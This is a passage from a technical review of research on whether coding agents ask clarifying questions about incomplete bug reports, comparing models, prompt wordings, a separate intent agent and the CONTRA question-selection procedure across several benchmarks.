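Llama 3.1 asked about shortened issues at nearly the same rate as complete ones, with differences of −3, −4 and 1 percentage points under the three prompts. Changing the wording roughly doubled the number of issues it asked about but did not improve its ability to pick the right ones. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the differences were 19, 67 and 54 points. It could evidently recognise most of the shortened issues even under the neutral prompt, but asked only when the evidence was very strong. If half the issues were complete, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 89% corresponds to a difference of about 78 points.

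A false negative rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Under the neutral prompt, DeepSeek-V2 had an accuracy of 69% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 60%. Under the moderate prompt, DeepSeek-V2 fell to 57% and Claude rose to 84%. Changing a few sentences of the prompt reversed the models' ranking, so a test with only one prompt would not reliably show which model detects gaps better.

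This also means no single wording is best for every model. A developer can look for a prompt that suits a particular model, but needs issues with known gaps to test it on, and has to repeat the search when the model changes.

Prompt wording also affected a later model. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tool-use tasks with missing details and added a note about the user to its instructions. Over 300 runs, it asked 124 questions when the note described a busy executive who should not be disturbed, and 266 when it described someone waiting to answer. The additional questions raised its average score for partial progress by about nine points. *Ask or Assume?* tests another approach on similarly shortened issues, in which a second agent judges whether information is missing.

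### What the answers recover

In the interaction setting of the repair experiment, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back helpful details and instructed it to ask for them, in at most three exchanges. The agent did not have to decide whether to ask, so the results show how well a model asks questions and uses the answers once it knows that something is missing.

All six models resolved significantly more issues with interaction than in the hidden setting, and significantly fewer than in the full setting. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained the most among the original four, with a relative increase of 74% over its resolve rate in the hidden setting. The published breakdown implies that Haiku resolved about 16% of the issues from the summary alone, 28% with interaction and 35% with the full issue, so interaction closed a little over 60% of the gap between the hidden and full settings.

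Both Claude 3.5 models reached about 80% of their full-setting performance, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. The simulated user could tell the agent which files to change, but agents in the full setting did not get that list, so the full setting isn't a strict upper limit.

File locations went along with better results for every model in the original test:

| Model | Issues where it obtained file locations | Resolve rate with locations | Resolve rate without them |
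|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 59.5% | 37.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 36.9% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 6.3% | 4.3% |

The models chose when to ask for locations, so the issues in the two groups may differ in difficulty, and Claude Sonnet's first figure is based on only a few dozen issues. Still, DeepSeek-V2 did worse without the locations than it had in the hidden setting, where it couldn't ask anything. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to the agent wasting turns searching for the error, when it had only 30 for the whole repair.

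The researchers also measured how much new information the answers added. They converted the text before and after the exchange into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and calculated the distance between them. By this measure, DeepSeek-V2 obtained the most new information, slightly more than either Claude model, but it made much less use of it when fixing the bug.

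### Exploring the code or asking at once

Some of the questions were about things that the agent could have looked up. One shortened issue reports that `InheritDocstrings`, a piece of code that copies documentation from a parent class to its subclasses, misses properties because of the way it checks for functions. A property is a method that other code reads like a stored value, and Python's function check rejects it:

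```python
import inspect

class Star:
    @property
    def mass(self):
        """Mass in kilograms."""

inspect.isfunction(Star.__dict__["mass"])   # False
```

Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where `InheritDocstrings` was located, which a text search would have shown. DeepSeek-V2 asked what the code was for, how it currently worked, and whether any existing tests demonstrated the problem. The simulated user didn't know about the tests, but the agent had access to the repository. Llama 3.1 asked whether there were any known workarounds, which would fit almost any bug report.

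Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked an average of 3.8 questions, compared with 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think it asked fewer because it explored the code first. Its questions reflected what it had found there. Haiku typically asked three questions whatever the issue was. Qwen 3 Coder skipped the questions so persistently that the researchers added a compulsory phase in which it could only ask questions. It then asked six on average, the most of any model, so it was able to write questions but didn't do so until it was required to. Because this phase came before any work on the problem, Qwen couldn't explore the code first and leave out questions that the code answered.

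Whether a model can fill in a missing detail from the code depends on the kind of detail. Pu and colleagues removed details from issues in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, and ran four models without a user to ask. With the complete issues, the models solved 87% to 96% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 57% to 64% when the missing detail concerned the goal, such as what the change should achieve, and 78% to 91% when it concerned an input, such as which file or data source to use. The group with missing inputs was small, but the result makes sense, since a model can look through the repository for a file but can't find the user's intentions there.

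How much an answer helps also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of these incomplete tasks and supplied the missing detail, which the agents couldn't ask for, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions an agent normally needed. On the tool-use tasks, supplying a missing goal at the 10% point raised the success rate to 78%, close to the 80% for complete tasks. Supplying it at 30% raised the rate to only 50%, and at 70% the agents did no better than those that never received it, which succeeded 40% of the time. These tasks took six to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action.

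The value of supplying missing inputs fell more slowly. Agents given the missing input halfway through still did slightly better than those without it, at 36% compared with 33%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents partly make up for missing inputs by exploring. If so, an agent should ask about an unclear goal straight away but can look around before asking about a file.

They make a stronger claim in their abstract, that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results for code repair contradict it. When the missing detail was a constraint, such as a threshold or a required method, supplying it at the 90% point gave a success rate of 68%, compared with 56% without it. Only 18 of the 84 tasks were code repairs, though, so neither conclusion is firm for bug reports.

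### How well the shortened issues represent real ones

The summaries are much shorter than the originals and written in a different style, so an agent could score well by asking whenever a report is brief, without recognizing what is missing. This makes the poor scores more informative than the good ones. Claude Sonnet 4's 89% doesn't show that it would notice one missing threshold in a long description. Llama 3.1 would hardly notice such a gap, since it couldn't tell a few vague sentences from a detailed report with developers' comments attached.

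Some real reports are as bare as the summaries. One issue in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, contains little more than a request for ASCII printing of singularity functions. Another, from the web framework Django, names the functions involved, describes how to trigger the problem and links to a related discussion. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give both as examples of naturally underspecified issues.

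Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, avoid artificial gaps by using issues as originally written. They collected 163 tasks from 31 repositories and had GPT-5.4 agents compare each issue with the developers' discussion and the finished repair to find requirements the issue didn't state. Two of the researchers then checked every entry. The tasks had an average of 4.5 unstated requirements each. One issue, for example, is about a program that strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The issue didn't mention that the repair had to leave the import of comma-separated files unchanged.

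Coding agents using models from 2026 resolved 31.5% of these tasks on average, and Zhou and colleagues identify a missed requirement as the main failure in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. Incomplete reports are evidently a problem in practice too. But the lists of requirements were drawn up with hindsight, and some of them may be choices that the developers happened to make. The benchmark also tests whether agents work out what is missing, not whether they ask about it.

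The three-turn limit is harder to defend. Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify it by saying that models which don't engage early struggle to interact meaningfully later. But under this limit, an agent that reads the code for five turns and then asks a precise question counts as having missed the gap. When Gulati and colleagues tested models on office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first question, on average, halfway through the task, and GPT-5.2 asked its first 43% of the way through. Those questions may well have come too late to be useful, but they show that the models had noticed something was missing.

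Some gaps become visible only after the agent starts working. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five gaps in each task and designed them to surface as the agent explored. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and about 11% when it had only the text of the request. On the repository tasks, four models from 2026 found between 24% and 36% of the gaps. A test that stops after three turns would miss most questions about gaps that surface during the work.

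The cooperative simulated user makes the repair results look better than they would be in practice. Someone reporting a bug usually doesn't know which files need changing and may take days to reply.

Memorisation distorts the hidden setting instead. Trinh and colleagues decided against using SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems. Given a shortened issue about two-digit years in web dates, Qwen 3 Coder recited what it remembered of the internet standards, concluded that the existing cutoff year was wrong and wrote a correct fix. It may have relied on general knowledge, or it may have remembered the actual repair, in which case it had no need to ask.

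### Testing whether a missing detail matters

Vijayvargiya and colleagues count every shortened issue as one that calls for a question. This is too strict. The `InheritDocstrings` summary, for example, names the faulty code, the symptom and the cause, so a competent programmer could find the function check and correct it. If an agent did so without asking, they would still count it as a false negative. Such cases were probably not rare, since Haiku resolved nearly half as many issues from the summaries alone as from the full reports.

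*LHAW* (Pu and colleagues) addresses this problem by running agents on each shortened task and sorting the missing details by how the attempts turn out. For SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers started with tasks that three reference models had each solved at least once in three attempts, so that a later failure would more likely come from the missing detail. They compared attempts by which of the project's tests passed, and selected 100 shortened versions of 75 tasks, of which 31 were outcome-critical, 34 divergent and 35 benign. The results show that an agent can often manage without a detail that someone has deliberately removed, but not how common each kind is, because the researchers chose the mix.

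The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, before and after it got access to a simulated user.

| Model | Runs with a question | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 45% → 48% | 88% → 85% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 26% → 52% | 88% → 74% | 89% → 91% |
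| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 39% → 35% | 82% → 91% | 94% → 86% |

Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, so its changes of four to nine points roughly show how much the results vary by chance. GPT-5.2 gained far more than that on the outcome-critical tasks, but it also asked many unnecessary questions. Even if it had asked in every run on an outcome-critical task, at least half of all its runs would have included a question about a task it could solve without help.

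GPT-5.2's scores before asking are exactly 0%, 100% and 100%, which is what the definitions would produce if the researchers had used its own runs to assign the labels. Labelling the tasks this way would probably explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of those in which the missing detail was supposedly critical, since a gap that stops one agent may not stop another that reads the code more thoroughly or guesses better. Some of GPT-5.2's failures were probably unrelated to the missing detail, because it solved only 72% of the same tasks when given the complete issue.

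Outside code repair, the "outcome-critical" label applied more consistently across models. On 50 tool-use tasks with that label, models solved at most 14% without a user to ask and between 52% and 76% with one. On the office tasks, they solved at most 15% without a user and between 15% and 20% with one. The agents often failed the office tasks even with complete instructions, which limited how much a user's answer could help.

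Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases instead of deleting them. On the office tasks, vague wording produced 173 outcome-critical gaps, 27 more than deletion did. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to pick a file confidently, whereas a missing phrase sometimes made them notice they needed to ask.

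## Giving the detection of gaps to a second agent

Changing the prompt made some coding agents better at asking about incomplete bug reports and others worse. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster instead gave the search for gaps to a second agent. They compared the two agents together with a single agent that had to look for gaps while it repaired the code.

### How the two agents divide the work

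The experiment uses shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified and runs the agents in OpenHands, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. A main agent explores the repository and edits the code. An intent agent reads the history of the work and decides whether the main agent needs something from the user. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the system for a test on short functions. Their paper, *CONTRA*, describes the intent agent as reviewing the action that the main agent proposes. The intent agent can therefore step in before the main agent acts on a guess.

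For example, the shortened issue about a method that fails on byte input omits the method's name. The main agent might search the repository, find several methods that could fit, and propose to edit one of them. The intent agent would then read the issue and the search results, see that neither identifies the method, and ask the user which method they mean. The main agent would continue with the user's reply in its history.

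In the single-agent version, the prompt includes an instruction to check for missing information at every turn and ask the user for it. Both versions therefore look for gaps throughout the task and can ask at any point, so the comparison is much fairer than one with an agent that had no instruction to ask.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster also tested a hidden and a full setting for comparison, like those in the earlier experiment. In another setting, the prompt stated that the issue was incomplete and required the agent to question the user before doing any work. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the number of issues calculated from the percentages.

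| Setting | Issues resolved, of 500 | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 274 | 54.80% |
| Shortened issue, one agent that also checks for gaps | 306 | 61.20% |
| Shortened issue, main agent and intent agent | 347 | 69.40% |
| Shortened issue, one agent that has to ask first | 352 | 70.40% |
| Full issue | 354 | 70.80% |

In *Ask or Assume?*, Claude solved 80 fewer issues when information was missing. The single agent made up 32 of that loss and the pair made up 73. The 41-issue difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 2.7 standard errors even if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The seven-issue difference between the pair and the full-issue result is well within the range of chance.

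In June 2026, Edwards and Schuster revised *Ask or Assume?* and extended its claim to open-weight models. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised version, the added model was Kimi K2.6. It resolved 61.60% of the issues as a single agent and 69.40% as a pair, almost the same gain as Claude's. The article also lists 72.80% for Kimi on complete issues, but that figure may come from the setting with compulsory questions, as the article's corresponding figure for Claude does.

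### Where the gain came from

Claude's pair asked questions about 344 of the 500 issues, averaging 3.06 questions on each. It resolved 66% of those 344 issues and 77% of the 156 on which it asked nothing. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* also gives the result on those 156 issues for the agent that couldn't ask, and its result on the other 344 follows by subtraction.

| Issues | Agent that couldn't ask | Main agent and intent agent |
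|---|---|---|
| 344 on which the pair asked | 153 resolved (44%) | 227 resolved (66%) |
| 156 on which the pair asked nothing | 121 resolved (78%) | 120 resolved (77%) |

The pair's whole gain over the hidden setting comes from issues on which it asked at least one question. This matters because a team of agents can write better code for reasons unrelated to questions. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) tested a team called iCAT-agent on the unshortened issues of SWE-bench Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team resolved 62.2% of them, while SWE-agent, a widely used framework, resolved 43.7% with the same model. That difference of 18.5 points is more than twice the difference between Edwards and Schuster's pair and their single agent.

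If the intent agent had improved the repairs by, say, making the main agent reconsider its plans, the pair should also have done better on the 156 issues where it asked nothing, but it resolved one fewer. These issues were easier than the others, but 35 of them remained unsolved without questions, so there was room for improvement.

The pair also asked earlier than the single agent. With Claude, the pair asked 41.8% of its questions early in the work, 43.4% in the middle and about 15% late. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, when an agent may already have built a lot of code on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues found on other tasks that an answer about the goal loses most of its value within the first third of the work, so late questions could account for much of the single agent's poorer result.

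The agent that had to ask first put 97.6% of its questions in the early part of the task and resolved slightly more issues than the pair, which spread its questions over the early and middle parts. When every issue is incomplete, asking everything at the start works just as well as spreading the questions out.

### Separate roles or extra effort

The published results list one model for each pair of agents, so both agents apparently share the same weights. Fang and colleagues also used the same model for every part when they rebuilt the system. The gain must therefore come from the different instructions, the extra computation, or both.

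The best evidence about the cause comes from the agent that had to ask questions first. It was a single Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it resolved 352 issues, so one agent could write good questions and use the answers at least as well as the pair. The ordinary single agent went wrong in deciding whether to ask. Telling it that the issue was incomplete fixed this as well as adding an intent agent did. A developer can't do this in practice, because some real issues are complete and nobody has labelled which ones.

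Kuhn and colleagues found that a model could recognise ambiguous trivia questions and still not ask about them, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) confirms this for newer models. Adding retrieved documents made the newer models even less likely to ask. A coding agent's history also fills with retrieved material as it opens files, which might be one reason why the single agent asked so late. But this can't fully explain why the intent agent asks sooner, since it reads the history too. A more likely reason is that asking is one of only two things the intent agent can do, whereas the single agent always has an obvious next step in the repair.

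Some of the pair's gain may come simply from spending more computation on finding gaps. The single agent checks for gaps in the same reply in which it chooses its next action, while the intent agent makes separate calls. A useful comparison would therefore be with a single agent that uses the same amount of computation in another way, such as reasoning longer before each action. Giving the single agent regular, separate calls devoted only to gaps would make it nearly the same system as the pair, because the pair's two agents share the same weights.

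The pair might also do better because it asks more questions, whether or not they are well chosen. The results for Kimi count somewhat against this. Its pair asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.71 questions per task, nearly three times Claude's average, but resolved the same number of issues as Claude's, 347. This is only an indirect test, because the two models also differ in how well they write code. A better test would limit the pair and the single agent to the same number of questions.

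Whatever the exact cause, the resolve rate rose by eight points while the model stayed the same. This fits the view that knowing when to ask is a capability of the whole agentic system and no longer of the model alone, which Scale AI puts forward in *HiL-Dynamics*, a tool for analysing how agents ask, explore and fail on incomplete tasks. A test of a model's readiness to ask therefore also measures the software around it.

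### Every issue in the test was incomplete

The pair could ask questions only about issues that had been shortened, so an agent that always asked couldn't raise a false alarm. This probably explains why compulsory questions did so well. The resolve rates don't measure how often the intent agent would interrupt someone who had written a complete report.

*Ask or Assume?* nevertheless describes the pair's uncertainty as well calibrated, because the pair asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. For a rough check against the results above, suppose a question was needed only if the agent that couldn't ask failed to resolve the issue. The pair asked about 191 of the 226 issues that agent failed to resolve (85%), but also about 153 of the 274 it resolved (56%).

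The 29-point difference means the pair had some ability to tell which issues it could manage alone, but it still asked about more than half of the issues that the same model had already resolved without help. Whether the model resolved an issue alone is a crude test of whether a question was needed, since an agent can fail because the bug is hard or succeed by luck on its only attempt. The test also counts a question as unnecessary even if the user would have been glad to be asked. Still, a false alarm rate anywhere near 56% would annoy most people, and the experiment doesn't capture this because its simulated user never gets annoyed.

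Kimi's pair asked about an even larger share of the issues, so the same two-agent design can lead different models to ask at quite different rates. The threshold for asking still depends on the model. Edwards and Schuster's design moves the decision to a separate agent but doesn't tell that agent how much of a burden a question is.

When Fang and colleagues included 80 complete tasks in their test on short functions, the intent agent's average F1 was only about two points higher than that of a single model prompted to ask. This doesn't overturn the result on repositories, because the two tests differ in many other ways. In particular, a short function has hardly any history for an intent agent to read.

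### One model with two scores

Matsnev tested an option between the single agent and the pair, in which one model scores the request and its own next action separately. This takes less compute than using two agents.

Before each action, the model writes a number *u* between 0 and 1 for how much the request leaves open. The prompt defines three points on the scale:

- 0 means that the request settles everything and has exactly one correct interpretation.
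- 0.5 means that at least one choice is open and the user probably has an unstated preference about it.
- 1 means that critical details are missing and many interpretations are equally valid.

The model then explains the number, chooses an action and gives a second number, *c*, for its confidence that the action will bring it closer to the goal. The rule for asking is

ask if *u* ≥ *θ*, with *θ* = 0.5.

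The rule does not use confidence in the action. The model writes *u* before it picks the action. Both numbers and their explanations stay in the history, where the model can refer to them later.

The tasks were simulated shopping and household chores, not code. Matsnev made half of them vague. In the shopping tasks, he removed details such as colour and material but kept the product type and price. In the household tasks, he removed either the object or the place, which produced goals like "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about a vague task received the original goal and carried on.

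Five models attempted 100 tasks with each method. Agents that reported only a single confidence score could also ask clarifying questions, and their prompts told them to do so when a goal was ambiguous. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Method | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: accuracy | Shopping: tasks completed | Household: F1 | Household: accuracy | Household: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
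| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 10.0% | 0.39 | 58% | 41.2% |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 29% | 7.9% | 0.50 | 63% | 41.1% |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 49% | 10.3% | 0.68 | 68% | 37.3% |

The separate score beat the other methods at deciding when to ask, with the highest F1 for every model on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks. But half of the tasks were vague, so always asking would again score 0.67 on F1 and 50% on accuracy. On the household tasks, the separate score matched that F1 and was more accurate, so it did help the models tell vague goals from complete ones. On the shopping tasks, it had a lower F1 than always asking and was no more accurate.

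Some of the shopping results are worse than guessing. The published rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, imply that it asked about 12 of 47 vague requests and 37 of 44 complete ones. This may be because a vague request, such as one for any shirt under $50, is easy to satisfy, while a complete one with a long list of required features may match nothing in the shop and give the model a reason to ask. If so, the model was still confusing difficult requests with unclear ones, which the separate score was supposed to prevent. GLM-4.7 did much better, with 72% accuracy on the shopping tasks, and its share of completed tasks rose from 11.2% with a single confidence score to 19.0%.

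Better decisions about asking didn't lead to more completed tasks overall. The average completion rate barely changed on the shopping tasks and fell by about four points on the household tasks. The whole fall came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose rate dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%, while the average of the other four models rose by about three points.

The threshold was hard to choose because, as with the wording of a prompt, a setting that suits one model can make another almost stop asking. Matsnev tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the average F1 on the household tasks was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.50. At 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked questions about fewer than 4% of the vague household goals, but DeepSeek had its best result, with an accuracy of 87%.

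The scores also vary between runs. DeepSeek asked about 93% of the vague household goals at a threshold of 0.5 and 98% at 0.75, but a higher threshold could not have made it ask about more goals if its scores had stayed the same. Each threshold had its own run and appeared in the prompt, so either chance or the prompt must have changed the model's behaviour.

Matsnev found that the confidence scores were also too high. With GPT-5.1, they exceeded the actual success rate for every method and every set of tasks. He suggests that an agent which has already chosen an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. His evidence concerns *c*, which the model writes after the action, and not *u*, which comes before it. It is therefore not a strong argument for a separate intent agent, even though such an agent hasn't chosen the action it reviews.

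The loss of task success that Matsnev calls capability dilution is another argument for separate roles. When he added the request score to the method that kept its scores in the history, GPT-5.1's success rate fell by about 10 to 16 points on each of the three ordinary sets of tasks, which had no deliberate gaps. The average loss over all five models and all the tasks was under one point, so the other models must have lost much less or even gained. Matsnev blames a fixed reasoning budget that the model must split between the task and the scores. He doesn't think a better prompt can solve this, and recommends training models to make the distinction themselves.

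The single agent in *Ask or Assume?* also had to check for gaps at every turn, so it may have lost some of its coding ability in the same way. The benefit of asking questions would have masked any such loss, since the agent still resolved 32 more issues than the one that couldn't ask. Running it on complete issues, with and without the instruction to check for gaps, would show how much the checking hurts its coding.

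## Four ways of deciding what to ask, compared on one benchmark

The intent agent in *Ask or Assume?* was tested only on incomplete issues, so it wasn't penalized for asking too often. A stricter comparison also needs complete tasks and a list of the questions worth asking. Fang and colleagues ran such a comparison in *CONTRA* (October 2026), with four methods: a plain prompt that lets the model ask, the intent agent, ClarifyGPT's comparison of sampled programs, and their own new procedure, also called CONTRA. CONTRA was clearly the best at choosing questions, but the programs the models then wrote were hardly any better.

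### Tasks with deleted information

The tasks come from ClarifyCodeBench, which largely the same team published in July 2026. Fang and colleagues started with competition problems from LiveCodeBench, which have full descriptions, sample inputs and outputs, and hidden tests. Two doctoral students deleted a little information from one to three places in each problem, without adding or rewording anything. For each gap, they wrote one "gold" question that a model should ask and took its answer from the deleted text.

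Of the 419 incomplete tasks, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three. The comparison in *CONTRA* adds 80 complete tasks. Each method can ask up to five questions per task, and GPT-4o judges whether each question matches one on the gold list. For precision, a question counts as needed only if it is the first to match a particular gold question, so every question about a complete task counts as unneeded.

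Fang and colleagues also use a score that rewards asking early, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR). A needed question earns 1 point at the first turn, about 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. In general,

TKQR = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ 1 / log₂(i + 1),

where hᵢ is 1 if question i is a new gold question and 0 otherwise, n is the number of questions asked, and m is the smaller of n and the number of gold questions. If a model asks one of three gold questions and then stops, both sums equal 1 and it gets full marks, although it missed two gaps. Recall doesn't have this problem, so precision, recall and F1 are the better guide here.

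The July test covered six models from 2024 and 2025, and they rarely found more than one gap. On tasks with a single gap, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked the right question 30% of the time. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both questions more than 8% of the time. The models were fairly good at noticing when a unit or the number of decimal places was missing, but the best model asked about only 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Some of these types of gap probably have very few examples, so the exact percentages mean little.

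### How CONTRA tests a question before asking it

ClarifyGPT detects a gap in a request only when sampled programs disagree, so it misses the gap if the model picks the same interpretation every time. CONTRA starts with a possible question and has the model write programs for two different answers to it. CONTRA needs no training and has four steps.

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds. In each round, it writes some questions from the request alone and others with the current list in view, and then merges duplicates. It stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a fixed limit. For each question, it writes two plausible answers that differ only on that point.
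2. The model drops questions that have nothing to do with the program's required behaviour, along with those the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it has to cite words in the request that support one answer and rule out the other.
3. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs for each answer and at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers. The system runs all six programs on every input. An output is stable if at least two of the three programs for the same answer produce it. The question survives if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.
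4. The model picks one of the surviving questions to ask. After each reply, it looks at the remaining questions again and either picks another or stops.

"Output the square of A + B" makes a convenient example. The task states that A and B are whole numbers from 1 to 2025. A model might list these questions:

- Should the program square the whole sum or only A?
- Can A be zero?
- Should the code contain comments?

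Comments don't affect what the program prints, so the model drops that question as irrelevant. The stated range rules out zero, so it drops that question as already answered. Only the question about what to square reaches the third step. With A = 2 and B = 3, the six programs might print the following:

| Answer the model has to assume | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Stable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
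| Square the whole sum | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Square only A | 7 | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The 13 comes from a program that mistakenly squared B as well. The system ignores it because the other two programs form a majority, whereas ClarifyGPT would treat a single faulty program as a sign of ambiguity. Since 25 and 7 differ, the system keeps the question. A question about whether to allow for results too large for a 32-bit integer might also reach this step, but the system would discard it because both groups of programs would print the same numbers.

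This step can catch some of the gaps that ClarifyGPT misses. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write programs to find the maximum of a mixed list, every program returned the largest number of any kind. CONTRA would make it write three programs that return the largest whole number instead, but only if the model thinks of the question in the first step. That step is a form of introspection, so the procedure still depends on the model's ability to imagine another interpretation.

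The third step can also discard good questions. Fang and colleagues point out that a failed check doesn't prove the two answers lead to the same behaviour. For the mixed list, a set of seven inputs might not include one that separates the two interpretations. Questions about which inputs can occur are even harder to check. If the question is whether a list can be empty, an empty list is invalid under one of the answers, so the system can't use the one input that would separate them.

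### Precision against recall

Fang and colleagues ran all four methods with four models. In direct prompting, the model must reply with either one question or the finished code. The intent agent reviews that choice and can ask a question instead. The table gives the F1 score for each combination.

| Model | Direct prompting | Intent agent | ClarifyGPT | CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9% | 17.1% | 19.9% | 35.4% |
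| GPT-5.5 | 24.1% | 25.5% | 23.5% | 42.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.1% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 37.6% | 17.1% | 50.5% |
| Average | 25.3% | 27.3% | 20.4% | 41.2% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every model, by 7 to 17 points. The intent agent, which had raised the resolve rate on repositories by eight points, clearly outperformed direct prompting only with Grok 4.5.

The results for GPT-5.5 show the trade-off between the methods. The question counts in this and later tables are derived from the published percentages.

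| Method with GPT-5.5 | Questions asked | Gold questions among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 118 | 70 | 59.3% | 15.1% |
| Intent agent | 274 | 94 | 34.3% | 20.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 659 | 132 | 20.0% | 28.5% |
| CONTRA | 339 | 170 | 50.1% | 36.7% |

With direct prompting, GPT-5.5 asked fewer than one question for every four tasks. Most of its questions were good, but it missed 85% of the gaps. Adding the intent agent produced 156 more questions, but only 24 of them (about 15%) were on the gold list, so the agent made the model ask more often but did little to help it find the right questions. ClarifyGPT found more gaps but asked about five questions for each gap it found. CONTRA asked only somewhat more questions than the intent agent, and 76 more of its questions were on the gold list.

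F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit every user. With GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, a question from direct prompting was more likely to be needed than one from CONTRA. A developer who hates interruptions could reasonably prefer direct prompting with these models and accept more wrong guesses. With GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA had both higher precision and higher recall.

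ClarifyGPT's results depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5-mini, it asked 1,274 questions and found 37% of the gaps, slightly more than CONTRA did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it asked 494 questions and found 18%. Gemini's programs probably agreed with each other more often, giving ClarifyGPT fewer of the disagreements it relies on to find gaps. ClarifyGPT's own study reports much higher precision, but that figure isn't comparable with these because it counts flagged tasks rather than individual questions.

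### Finding questions is easier than choosing among them

With every model, the first step of CONTRA found most of the gold questions in about four rounds. But each round also added many questions that weren't among them, which lowered precision.

After the filters in the second and third steps, the remaining candidates included 50.2% of the gold questions on average, with a precision of 21.6%. Their average F1 was 28.9%, barely better than the intent agent's. In the final step, the model picks questions one at a time and decides when to stop. This reduced recall to 38.0% but more than doubled precision to 45.4%. Some of that change comes from the limit of five questions, which applies only in the final step.

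Fang and colleagues also ran CONTRA with GPT-5-mini and left out one component at a time, a type of experiment known as an ablation.

| Version of CONTRA | Questions asked | Gold questions among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 442 | 160 | 36.2% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Without the relevance check | 502 | 157 | 31.3% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| Without the check for answered questions | 567 | 150 | 26.5% | 32.4% | 29.1% |
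| Without running programs | 642 | 180 | 28.0% | 38.9% | 32.6% |
| Without the final selection | 811 | 170 | 21.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

Running programs is the most elaborate part of the procedure, but leaving it out lowered F1 by less than three points. Running them removed 180 unneeded questions, along with 20 needed ones. The final selection removed 359 unneeded questions and only ten needed ones. Even without running programs, CONTRA scored almost 13 points higher than ClarifyGPT with the same model.

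Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from listing many questions first and then being strict about which to ask. A developer could get much of it with a few extra prompts and no sandbox for running code. However, the ablations cover only GPT-5-mini. A model that judges its own questions better might need the programs even less, or it might write better programs and benefit more from them.

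In CONTRA-Flash, a version that needs less computation, the model first picks a question and then puts it through the checks. This cut the number of checks by 83% to 96% for three of the models, and their F1 changed by less than two points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, F1 fell from 50.5% to 35.7%, slightly below its result with direct prompting.

### Better questions hardly improved the code

After the questions and answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a final program for each incomplete task. With GPT-5.5, pass@1 was 62.5% for direct prompting, 63.7% for the intent agent, 64.0% for ClarifyGPT and 64.6% for CONTRA. With Gemini, it was 56.1% for direct prompting and 57.3% for CONTRA. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 received answers to 100 more gold questions than with direct prompting and wrote about seven more correct programs.

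Many of the deleted details apparently didn't matter much. Fang and colleagues discuss three failures in detail in *ClarifyCodeBench*, and in two of them the text that remains still settles the answer. One task describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and up to 100 operations that add a card or remove the top one. The students deleted the statement that the stack always has at least one card. But 100 cards can't run out before the last of 100 operations, so this follows from the rest of the description. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, as this shortened version shows:

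```python
stack = [0] * 100   # correct
stack = []          # the model's version
```

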